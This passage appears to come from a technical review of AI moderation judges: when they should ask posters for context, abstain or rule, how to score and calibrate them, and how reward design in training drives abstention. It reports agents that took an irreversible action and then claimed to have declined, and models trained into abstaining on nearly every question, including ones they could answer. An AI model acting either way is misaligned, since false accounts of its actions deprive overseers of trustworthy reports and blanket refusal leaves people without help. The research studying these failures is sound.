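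The text posted with an image or video is usually the best evidence of purpose, partly because viewers see it too. If someone who secretly enjoys a video of a killing posts it with a caption condemning the violence, viewers still see a condemnation, and a rule about what the post expresses may allow it. Viewers don't see an explanation on an appeal form. But a caption is weak evidence of facts outside the post, such as whether the woman in a nude photograph agreed to its publication.

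Account history is harder to fake than a caption because most of it predates the post in question. A surgeon's five years of teaching videos support a medical purpose, while earlier posts mocking the dead count against one. A short history should count as missing evidence, not as a bad sign, since a frightened witness may open a new account for safety. The platform also has to make sure that its judge relies on the account's past posts and not on the poster's apparent race or sex, which influenced some of the models in Davidson's experiments.

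An unsupported statement of purpose should change the judge's assessment slightly, and less so the more the person could gain by lying. If the same person wrote the caption and the reply, their agreement adds almost no evidence. Such a statement is mainly useful for finding evidence the judge can check. "I'm a doctor" leaves little to check, but "our paediatrician asked for these pictures on Friday" points to a message that the father in Houston was able to show a detective.

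## Experiments on asking for missing context

A question is useful to a judge only if its possible answers lead to different verdicts. Take an uncaptioned video of bodies in a morgue, judged under the same rules as the theory section's video of a dying man. "Why are you sharing this?" is useful, but "Which city is the morgue in?" isn't, because the verdict is the same for Tehran and Mashhad. The rules determine which questions are useful. Whether the morgue is part of a hospital doesn't matter under these rules, but it could decide the case under Meta's ban on visible innards in non-medical settings.

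The judge would still learn a good deal about the video from the answer to the question about the city, so a model that picks questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty might ask it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in assistants that ask users to clarify what they want.

### Training a model to ask about an image

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built ClearVQA, a set of about 21,000 ambiguous questions about images. They took clear questions from older tests and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous. For example, a question asking which popular city has a certain type of bus became one asking where the bus can be found, and a misspelling turned "bears" into "beers". Because the researchers kept the original questions, they knew what each user was supposed to mean.

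LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads images, was trained in two stages. It first imitated worked examples, in which a model asks about an ambiguous question but answers a clear one directly. It then learned from pairs of responses in which the one marked as better asked about an ambiguous question instead of guessing, or answered a clear question correctly instead of asking a needless question. During testing, GPT-4 played the user and could reply only "yes" or "no". If three attempts failed to establish what the user meant, the model had to answer without the exchange.

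On an equal mix of ambiguous and clear questions, the best trained model asked for clarification on about 54% of the ambiguous ones. Its published precision of 94% implies that it also asked about roughly 3.5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o, prompted to ask when a question seemed ambiguous, asked about 44% of the ambiguous questions and about 19% of the clear ones. The trained model's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 31.6% when it had to answer directly and 37.9% when it could ask. Replacing the exchange with a description of the image gave 33.3%, so most of the gain came from learning what the user meant. On 400 ambiguous questions that people had written themselves, the model asked less often (41%), and its accuracy rose by 4.4 points.

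Needless questions would be a bigger problem on a platform, where most posts can be judged without more context. If 100 posts in 10,000 lacked context, a judge with these rates would ask questions about 54 of them and about 350 of the other 9,900. About 87% of its questions would be needless.

### Imagining the answers before asking

ClearVQA's training favours asking for clarification whenever a question is ambiguous, even if the clarification would make little difference. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, REVOIR, that estimates in advance how much difference the clarification would make. The question "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", for example, is ambiguous because there are several versions of the film.

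1. A language model lists up to five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts the answer it would give now and scores that answer against each meaning. The weighted average is the value of answering immediately.
3. It drafts five possible questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of a user with each meaning in mind, updates its weights, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that answer.
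4. It averages the scores for each question and subtracts the cost to the user of reading and replying.
5. If the best question is worth more than answering immediately, it asks, then repeats the process with the real reply.

The third step would rule out asking which city the morgue is in, because the judge would imagine the answers "Tehran" and "Mashhad" and draft the same verdict for both.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that ask questions to reduce uncertainty. When GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous factual questions, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A small Llama model scored 0.49 out of 1 when it asked nothing, 0.54 after about two questions and 0.55 after more than five, so most of the benefit came early. The same model also scored 0.54 when it was simply prompted to reason and ask, but it asked nearly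 four questions.

The other test was planning meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask about them, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. Part of its lead came from showing it examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as a model that always asked, but with an eleventh of the questions. A moderation judge might benefit similarly from past cases in which investigators had established the poster's purpose.

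More reasoning did not replace this calculation. With only an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning models abstain less.

### When mistakes are easy to correct

REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer. With the small Llama model and the largest conversation allowance, it asked 5.6 questions on average when its answer was final. When users could respond to the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections on average, and its answers were slightly better. The other methods had more exchanges in total when corrections were possible.

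Removing a post and waiting for an appeal is similar to asking first, but has the advantage that only people who object have to write. In the theory section's example of the video of a dying man, asking first has an expected loss of 0.5 if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose the platform instead removes the video immediately and restores it if the poster explains, that all honest posters write in and no violators do, and that handling each explanation adds 0.5 to the loss. If a share d of the harm from a wrongful removal occurs before the video is restored, the expected loss is 0.7 × (10d + 0.5). Removing first therefore has a lower expected loss than asking first only when d is below about 2%.

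A warning screen does less damage while the platform waits. The platform could screen the video immediately, lift the screen if the poster explains and remove the video if they don't. With the theory section's figures for a screen, the expected loss is 0.35 + 1.3d, so acting first is better when d is below about 12%. Acting before asking is therefore easier to justify when the measure is reversible, but the platform still has to correct mistakes quickly. The Brazilian breast cancer post, for example, came back too late for the awareness month.

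Corrections in moderation also mostly concern posts that were wrongly removed. REVOIR's simulated users saw every wrong answer and could object, but a platform may never hear about a post it wrongly left up.

### Where asking goes wrong

People tend to ask at the first sign of doubt. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people rate how likely they would be to ask or act in various situations. In one, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Across the situations, introducing some uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, but adding more had no further effect. Making a mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised the rating by about 4.5 points. That effect is small, but the agents in *AGENTABSTAIN* hardly reacted to the stakes.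 A judge that copied the human habit would ask too often. For example, if a post like the dying man's video had a 5% chance of breaking the rules, leaving it up would have an expected loss of 0.3, which is less than the loss from asking.

Models trained to ask can also stop too soon. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share recovered from 28% to 78%. Without asking questions, the model recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than guess better. But when the trained models could decide when to stop, they usually asked too few questions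 and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. A platform might do better to set the number of questions itself.

The same researchers then had 76 people use the assistant to recreate a picture. With the trained version, people got closer to the target and answered 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9. They also finished sooner, although both the questions and the answers were longer. A platform may get better results from one full question about what a video shows, who filmed it and why the user is sharing it than from several short ones.

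A model may also ask about the wrong thing. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to decide when and what to ask. Five language models answer the same request, and software groups the answers by meaning. If even one answer differs from the other four, the system treats this as a sign that something is missing. It then drafts three questions, simulates a reply to each, has the five models answer again, and keeps the question that reduces disagreement the most. Yang and colleagues used the results to train a single model. On one test set, selecting questions this way raised the share aimed at the right missing fact from 43% to 55%.

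For a judge, the second round of answers could help show whether a disagreement was about a missing fact or about the rule, as with the reclaimed slurs discussed earlier. But this method can't detect a gap that all five models overlook. Most of the frontier models in *RuleSafe-VL* treated most underdetermined posts as decidable, so five of them might agree on a verdict that none could justify.

Finally, a model may get the right fact and still fail to use it. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) uses 2,310 mathematics problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. A second model has the fact and provides it only if the request identifies it. Asking "What is the missing value of a(1)?" works, but a general request for help doesn't.

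| Model | Obtained the missing fact | Correct once it had the fact | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 56% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 | 81% | 91% | 74% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80% | 86% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 31% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 5% | 3% |

Gemini was best at obtaining the missing fact but much worse than Gemma and GPT-5.1 at solving the problem. Showing it four examples of good requests lowered its overall accuracy to 33%. A platform should therefore test separately whether its judge asks the right question and whether it then reaches the right verdict.

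### A poster is not a cooperative user

The people and simulated users in these experiments had no reason to mislead the model. In REVOIR's mathematics, the assistant and the user have the same goal, and Tsvilodub and colleagues told their participants that they and the requester wanted the same thing. The missing fact was usually what the user wanted, so the user knew it best. By contrast, a poster may know why he shared a video but gain by giving a different reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did test inattentive users, who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still performed well, although these users weren't lying.

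Because posters may lie, the wording of a judge's question matters. In ClearVQA, volunteers rated the trained model's questions as clearer than GPT-4o's because they suggested a specific meaning, usually in the form "Are you asking about…?" But a judge that asks "Did you post this for medical training?" tells a dishonest poster what to say. An open question such as "Where did you get this video, and why are you sharing it?" also asks for the missing facts, and it requires the poster to supply details that the judge might be able to check.

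REVOIR could account for lying if its simulated replies included lies. The judge might simulate a reply in which someone who enjoys the deaths claims to be helping families find their relatives, and it would then assign a lower value to asking the question. This would require an estimate of how many violators lie, and there seems to be no public figure for that.

Often there is nobody to ask, because the poster has abandoned the account or a grader's test prompt never came from a real user.

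### Searching and requesting records

A judge that can't ask for missing context may still be able to look for it, as human moderators do. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025) reports that over 84% of surveyed Reddit moderators at least sometimes leave the review queue to look for context. They most often read the surrounding conversation, and many also check the user's history or how the team handled similar cases.

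*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) gives AI agents moderation tasks that require such a search. In one, a request for advice looks ordinary until the agent reads seven weeks of the user's comments and learns that the user is going through bankruptcy, which makes the post harmful. In another, a user who posts the same link in several communities looks like a spammer but is legitimately promoting an open-source project. Searching can therefore reveal reasons to remove a post or to keep it.

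A judge could also request specific records from the platform, such as the account's age, the comments under the post, or the provenance record from the original upload. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes an interviewee who said that correct decisions are difficult even with a solid policy because "there's so much missing context", and adds that standard review tools may not display everything relevant. Under the theory section's penalty of 0.3, looking at the account's other posts would carry a lower penalty than questioning the poster, even if nobody lied. A grader could request the chatbot's instructions or the researcher's notes on who the user was supposed to be.

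### Verdicts that depend on the missing fact

If no source can supply the fact, the judge can return a conditional verdict, which gives the correct decision for each possibility. For the morgue video, it might be "Remove if the poster is celebrating the deaths; otherwise keep it up behind a warning screen." Anyone who later learns the poster's purpose can apply the verdict without judging the video again.

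The closest research concerns ambiguous requests to chatbots. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list the possible interpretations of a request and answer each one in a single response, without another round of conversation. The training rewarded the models for covering the valid answers to an ambiguous request and for not inventing alternatives when the request was clear. The trained models covered more of the valid answers than the baselines.

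The REVOIR experiments produced similar evidence by accident. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly with some reasoning, it outscored every interactive method tried with it. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring probably exaggerated the advantage because it didn't penalise long answers, but listing several possible answers can evidently replace a clarifying question to some extent.

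Conditional verdicts would suit a matching bank, because people post the same file with different captions. The bank could store the verdict for the morgue video once, and a model reading each new caption could apply the relevant part. Graders could also use conditional verdicts, for example to report that a chatbot's realistic picture of a gunshot victim is acceptable if the user teaches forensic medicine but harmful if the user wants to torment a family. The developer could then see which results depend on assumptions about the user.

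Writing out the verdict for each possible purpose also shows whether the missing fact matters. If the verdicts are all the same, the judge can rule immediately.

Current models may not be reliable enough to write conditional verdicts. In *RuleSafe-VL*, the best model judged a post correctly under every supplied context only 35% of the time, so most of its conditional verdicts would probably contain at least one mistake. The number of conditions can also grow quickly. Three purposes, two audiences and two possible origins make twelve combinations, so the judge should include only the facts that change the verdict.

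## How to score a judge that may withhold its verdict

Suppose a tester gives three AI judges the same 100 posts. Sixty are decidable, meaning the evidence and the rules settle the verdict, and the other 40 are underdetermined. Judge A rules on every post and gets 54 of the 60 decidable ones right. Judge B correctly abstains on 36 of the 40 underdetermined posts, but it also abstains on 12 of the decidable ones. It gets 46 of the remaining 48 decidable posts right. Judge C abstains on every post.

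Accuracy on the decidable posts ranks A first with 90%, ahead of B with 77% and C with zero. The tester could instead find out why people shared the 40 underdetermined posts and mark all 100 verdicts, but that would make the scoring worse. If half of all guesses are correct, A gets 74 posts right and B gets 48, so A gets credit for 20 verdicts it had no basis to give.

A fairer score gives 1 point for a right verdict or a warranted abstention and nothing for a needless abstention. It subtracts k points for a wrong verdict or for any verdict on an underdetermined post.

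| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| Warranted abstentions | 0 | 36 | 40 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong or unwarranted verdicts | 46 | 6 | 0 |
| Score | 54 − 46k | 82 − 6k | 40 |

B has the highest score for every k up to 7. C scores higher than A once k exceeds about 0.3, so on this test a judge that never rules outscores one that always does, even if the penalty for a bad verdict is only a third of the reward for a good one.

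A platform can choose k by deciding how sure it wants its judge to be before it rules. If a judge knows that a post is decidable, ruling raises its expected score only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 87.5% when k is 7. A platform that considers wrongful removals worse than missed violations could use a separate k for each.

The ranking also depends on the mix of posts. If only 5 posts in 100 were underdetermined and the judges kept the same error rates, A would score 85.5 − 14.5k and B about 77.3 − 3.7k. A would then lead until k reached about 0.75. Testers should publish the counts in the table as well as the total, so that a platform can reweight them to match the mix in its own queue.

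### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how a judge that abstains below a confidence threshold would perform at every threshold. The tester ranks the posts by the judge's confidence, lets it rule on the top one, then the top two, and so on, and plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The area under the curve summarizes the results in one number. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is more useful to a platform that already knows how many posts its reviewers can handle.

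*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to confident errors. If a judge makes one error in ten posts, moving that error from second place to first in the confidence ranking raises the area from 0.19 to 0.29. Moving it from last place to ninth raises the area by only 0.01, although each move swaps just one pair of neighbours. An error in first place counts at every level of coverage, and at the lowest levels there are few other verdicts to dilute it.

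Their alternative divides the number of errors the judge lets through by the total number of posts, including those on which it abstained. Each step up the ranking then adds the same amount, 0.01 in this example, and the area is the average risk of an error that nobody catches. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six datasets, the new measure substantially changed how those methods ranked on five of them.

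Neither area shows whether a judge abstained for the right reason. Computing either one requires a correct verdict for every post, but the evidence in an underdetermined post doesn't support any verdict. If the tester labels such a post by the poster's true purpose, a lucky confident guess improves the curve. Both areas also depend only on the order of the confidence scores, and as the theory section showed, those scores don't distinguish missing context from a picture that is hard to read.

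### Guaranteeing agreement with people

A curve describes past cases, while a platform wants some assurance about the next ones. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, provide one for judges that compare two chatbot answers or two summaries and pick the one people would prefer. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α, and a tolerated chance, δ, that the guarantee fails. The method then ensures, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

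P(the judge agrees with people | the judge rules) ≥ 1 − α

A judge that may abstain needs a good measure of confidence, and the obvious ones were poor. In one dataset, GPT-4's own probabilities differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues replaced them with "simulated annotators". The judge sees a few choices that one person made earlier and predicts what that person would choose now. It repeats this for up to five people, and its confidence is low when the predictions conflict. This method reduced the gap to under 10 points. But the gap also fell to about 11 points when the earlier choices were random, so much of the improvement may have little to do with imitating people.

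The next step uses about 500 cases with known human preferences to set the threshold. It starts with a very strict threshold and gradually relaxes it, calculating at each setting how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the sample. If the judge rules on 200 cases and disagrees with people on 10, the observed rate is 5%, but with δ at 10% the upper bound is about 7.6%. The method stops relaxing the threshold before this bound exceeds α.

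Jung and colleagues also chain several judges together. A cheap model goes first and defers to a stronger one when its confidence is below its threshold. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it ruled on every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain ruled on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 made under a fifth of the rulings. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of trials.

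This is strong evidence that calibration achieves its goal of agreeing with the majority of people who saw the same input. People disagreed more on the cases where the judges abstained, with an average of 82% of annotators siding with the majority, compared with 90% on the cases the judges decided. Such a system can find posts that people disagree about, but it has the same weakness as Meta's tests against experienced reviewers, because people who all lack the same fact can agree with one another.

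Suppose reviewers see 100 uncaptioned copies of the video of the dying man, 30 of which break the rules, and leave them all up. A judge that does the same would meet any target for agreement with the reviewers, despite 30 wrong verdicts. Using labels from people who have investigated each post would fix this. The 30 errors would then count in the calibration and make the judge more cautious, although this could greatly reduce coverage if the judge's confidence doesn't distinguish these videos from posts it gets right.

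### Searching before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a search for evidence. Its judges decide whether a model has answered a factual question correctly. If a judge is unsure, the system searches the web with the original question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge rule again under a second threshold. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains. The method calibrates both thresholds together to rule on as many answers as possible within a chosen error rate.

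With wrong verdicts limited to 20%, search raised the share of answers that a small judge, Qwen3-8B, ruled on in one test from 7% to 82%. When it judged a larger model's answers to the same questions, that share rose from 22% to 47%. But search also made the same judge less certain on 14–29% of answers, depending on the test, often because the results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. The second threshold is meant to turn such cases into abstentions.

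On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, adding search raised coverage from 5% to 74%. Most of that gain may not come from the evidence. Having the judge review its own verdict without new evidence raised coverage only to 7%, and Badshah and colleagues conclude that the evidence made the difference. But their search prompt with no results in it raised coverage to 57%, accounting for 52 of the 69 points gained, perhaps because the empty space made the judge readier to reject unsupported answers. A platform that adds a search step should also test its search prompt with no results in it.

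The guarantee is also weaker than the coverage figures suggest. It holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs and keeps the one with the best coverage. Error rates still stayed within the limit in the experiments. When Badshah and colleagues applied a strict correction for the search over pairs, coverage fell from 82% to 5% on the first test and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. They consider the correction far too cautious, and the true coverage probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures. A 20% error limit is also lenient for moderation. With a 5% limit, even without the correction, the same judge ruled on 12% of answers in the easiest of four tests and on almost none in the others.

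A search would help more with finding out where a post came from than why a stranger posted it. The judge in this system also never states what information it lacks. Its prompt allows only "True" or "False" and instructs it to use its best judgment if the results are inconclusive. The software then withholds the verdict if the confidence score is too low.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

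Both guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as the calibration set. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of the captioned posts it decides and on 30% of the uncaptioned ones, with the same confidence on both. If a tenth of the calibration posts have no caption, its error rate is 7.5%, within a 10% limit. If a war then begins and witnesses upload footage in such a hurry that half the posts have no caption, the same judge's error rate rises to 17.5%.

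*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that calibration is a property of a judge on a particular distribution of cases. After a change of task, a judge may still rank answers in the right order while its probabilities become unusable, which matters when a score of 0.8 decides whether a person sees the post. The calibration cases can also differ from the test cases from the start. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that people build calibration sets to study a judge's mistakes and test sets to reflect realistic use. A calibration set full of morgue photographs and nude paintings would be good for finding errors but a poor sample of an ordinary queue.

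A version of this problem arises when a developer calibrates a grader once and reuses that calibration for each new chatbot in a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate differences in how the grader errs on different models can materially distort the estimates, most of all in comparisons between models.

The guarantee can hold under some changes. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. The judges still met the 85% target in 91% of trials, though coverage fell from 63% to 55%. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got substantially different pages, but the error rates stayed within the limits. Both changes were fairly mild, and neither altered how often a necessary fact was missing.

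A platform can protect itself by having people investigate a fresh sample of decided posts regularly, and immediately after a major event. It can also calibrate captioned and uncaptioned posts separately. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which reviews these methods, describes variants that give each group its own guarantee. In the example, captioned posts would still meet the 10% limit during the war, and the judge would have to abstain on uncaptioned ones.

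### Matched sets

To find out whether a judge responds to missing context, a tester can show it the same image several times and change only the context. The right response to the image alone is to abstain or ask. One added context should make the judge permit the post, and another should make it remove the post. The photograph of the lesion would give a set like this:

| Version | Right response |
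|---|---|
| The photograph alone | Abstain, or ask why someone posted it |
| With the cancer charity's caption about symptoms | Leave up with a label |
| With a leering caption, in a group that trades nude pictures | Remove |
| With the caption "Day three" | Abstain, or ask why someone posted it |

If the test left out the last version, a judge could score well by abstaining whenever a caption is absent, without considering what the caption needs to establish. The test also needs some images that can be judged without a caption, such as the Venus of Willendorf, to catch judges that abstain on every uncaptioned image.

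The judge earns credit only if it handles every version in the set correctly. Judges A and C would score zero because each gives one kind of response regardless of the evidence, and so would any judge that ignores the context. A judge that chose at random among abstaining, permitting and removing would get the first three versions all right at most 3.7% of the time, and all four at most 1.6%. The method extends the pairs in *AGENTABSTAIN*, where Liu and colleagues also gave no credit for getting only one version right. It is as strict as the paired measure in *RuleSafe-VL*, on which the best model scored only 35%.

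For tasks that change something, Liu and colleagues check the record of what the agent did as well as what it wrote, because some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have declined. This check is also worth copying, since a moderation judge could similarly remove a post and add that it needs more context. The tester should count that as a removal.

The policy in the prompt must not contain a default for unclear cases, or that default will be the right answer when the judge sees only the photograph. The contexts that permit and forbid the post should be about equally long and explicit, so that the judge can't tell them apart by style. They should cover provenance and audience as well as purpose. For the painted nude, one version could add the museum's catalogue entry and another a record from an image generator. If a judge passes 60 of 100 sets, its true pass rate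 could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Narrowing that range to five points either way takes roughly 370 sets.

A separate score should record whether the judge named the missing fact. A judge that abstains on the lesion because "the image may be sensitive" still gets credit for avoiding an unwarranted verdict, but nobody could turn its reply into a useful question. The tester can check the named fact by supplying it. A judge that asks who posted the photograph and why scores here, because the answers separate the charity from the man in the nude-picture group, but one that asks which camera took the picture does not.

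*EARS* (2026), a paper on AI systems that divide work among several models, is a precedent for marking reasons automatically. It uses a model to decide whether a request can be solved and, if not, which category of reason for abstaining applies. An off-the-shelf model was unreliable at this, so the method tests the model against human labels, has a second model analyse the mistakes, and revises the instructions when accuracy is too low, for example below 80%. A tester who wants a model to mark the named facts would need a similar check, especially since Xu and colleagues found that AI judges often mark down a justified abstention.

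### Cases that informed people still dispute

Some posts divide people even when everyone has the full context, as the footage of the attack in Nigeria divided the Oversight Board. These posts don't belong in matched sets, which need a single right response for each version. The tester can find such posts by giving several people all the known facts about each post and checking whether they still disagree.

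The design of the rating form affects the result. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. If they can mark only one, a rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are defensible has to choose, and the data look the same as if the rater had been certain. In one test with five models, the usual selection method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the best available.

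That figure depends on an assumption. The dataset combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20% or less, the usual method picked the best judge. At 30%, it picked a judge whose decisions to allow or suppress a comment matched people's 55% of the time, although another judge matched them 84% of the time. Since nobody knows the true share, the safest course is to collect better answers. For moderation, the form should offer "I need another fact" and "informed people could reasonably decide either way" as separate options, because a single "maybe" wouldn't show whether context was missing or the standard was disputed.

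In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) show how to score a model differently on questions where people agree and questions where they don't. They used 300 TikTok posts about a German state election, all of which the platform had removed, and five questions that people had answered about each post. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.48 for whether it was intolerant. For questions above a conventional cut-off of 0.667, they treated the majority answer as correct and calculated F1. For questions below it, they compared the share of a model's five runs that answered yes with the share of people who did.

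One of their measures for the disputed questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two shares. If three people in five call a post intolerant and the model does so in every run, the gap is 0.4 and the post adds 0.16. Zero is a perfect score. (They also used Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and it gave a similar picture.)

| Model | F1, political content | Brier score, intolerance |
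|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 0.95 | 0.20 |

On intolerance, the question closest to moderation, the medium-sized model in each family reflected the division among people better than the largest one. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make them too confident on such questions. But the largest Qwen model did best on the other two disputed questions, which asked what kind of entertainment a post offered. Nearly all the models did poorly on those two, with Brier scores of 0.25 or worse. A model that answered yes half the time on every post could never score worse than 0.25.

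Two changes would make this approach fit the problem of missing context. Ruiz and colleagues divided their data by question, so "intolerant" counts as disputed even for posts on which everyone agreed. A test of AI judges should instead divide the data by post. It should also collect answers after giving people the context, because some of the disagreement about intolerance may have come from different guesses about what the poster meant.

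When raters who know the poster's purpose still disagree about a post, the judge should not be penalized for either verdict if a substantial share of them marked that verdict as reasonable. The best response is to report that the rule leaves the matter open and defer to someone with the authority to settle it. A judge that abstains and asks for the poster's purpose should get no credit for naming a missing fact, because the raters had that fact and still disagreed.

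## How to train a judge to ask or abstain

If training rewards a language model only for right answers, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so the model has no incentive to abstain. The usual correction is to give a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer.

If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). This is the threshold from the previous section, 0.5 when k is 1 and 0.75 when k is 3. A developer can in theory set any level of caution by choosing k, but training with this reward can produce a model that hardly answers at all.

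### Group-based reinforcement learning

Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows.

1. The model answers the same question several times, often eight, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program or a grader gives each answer its reward.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's "advantage".
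4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its original version.

Suppose k is 1 and, of eight answers, two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.25. Before the division, the advantages are 1.25 for a right answer, 0.25 for an abstention and −0.75 for a wrong answer, so the model learns to abstain a little more and to give the right answer a lot more. If all eight answers are abstentions, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if it could have answered it.

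### Why models stop answering

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with k set to 1. Early in training, many groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups abstaining always has a higher advantage than answering wrongly. In the run with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning.

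Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, show that a small increase in the reward for abstaining can make a model abstain far more often. They kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1 and varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions. A small Granite model abstained on 7% of questions when that reward was −0.25, on 78% when it was 0, and on all of them when it was 0.3. A Qwen model abstained on only 41% at 0.3.

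Comparing the reward for answering every question with the reward for abstaining explains most of the difference. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so it would have averaged −0.06 per question by answering them all. That is worse than abstaining for a reward of 0 but better than abstaining for −0.25. Qwen got 67.5% right and would have averaged 0.35, slightly more than the 0.3 for abstaining.

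*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a model can stop answering even questions it knows. One condition is that answering everything loses points on average. Another is that the model uses some of the same internal machinery to decide whether to answer easy and hard questions, so penalties on hard questions also make it less willing to answer easy ones.

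The penalty for drifting from the original model should keep the model from learning to abstain almost always, but it weakens as the model stops answering. If the model answers with probability a, the effects of the reward and the penalty on its tendency to answer are both multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001, so once the model has almost stopped answering, neither can change it much. Meanwhile, its average reward has risen from below zero to about zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

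Che and colleagues observed this in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 questions it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained once, also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

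Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the penalty k that the developer chose for wrong answers. Suppose that seven of eight answers are abstentions and one is wrong. The average reward is −k/8 and the standard deviation is k√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.6, for any k. A right answer in its place would have an advantage of +√7, so the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. With k at 4.5, the intended threshold was 82%. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) notes a similar cancellation when the developer gives a credit for abstaining, and leaves out the division for that reason.

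Training can also fail to teach a model to abstain. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reward. After training, it never abstained, although a third of its answers were wrong. This is a good reason to begin training with worked examples of abstaining or asking, as ClearVQA's two-stage training does.

### Three repairs

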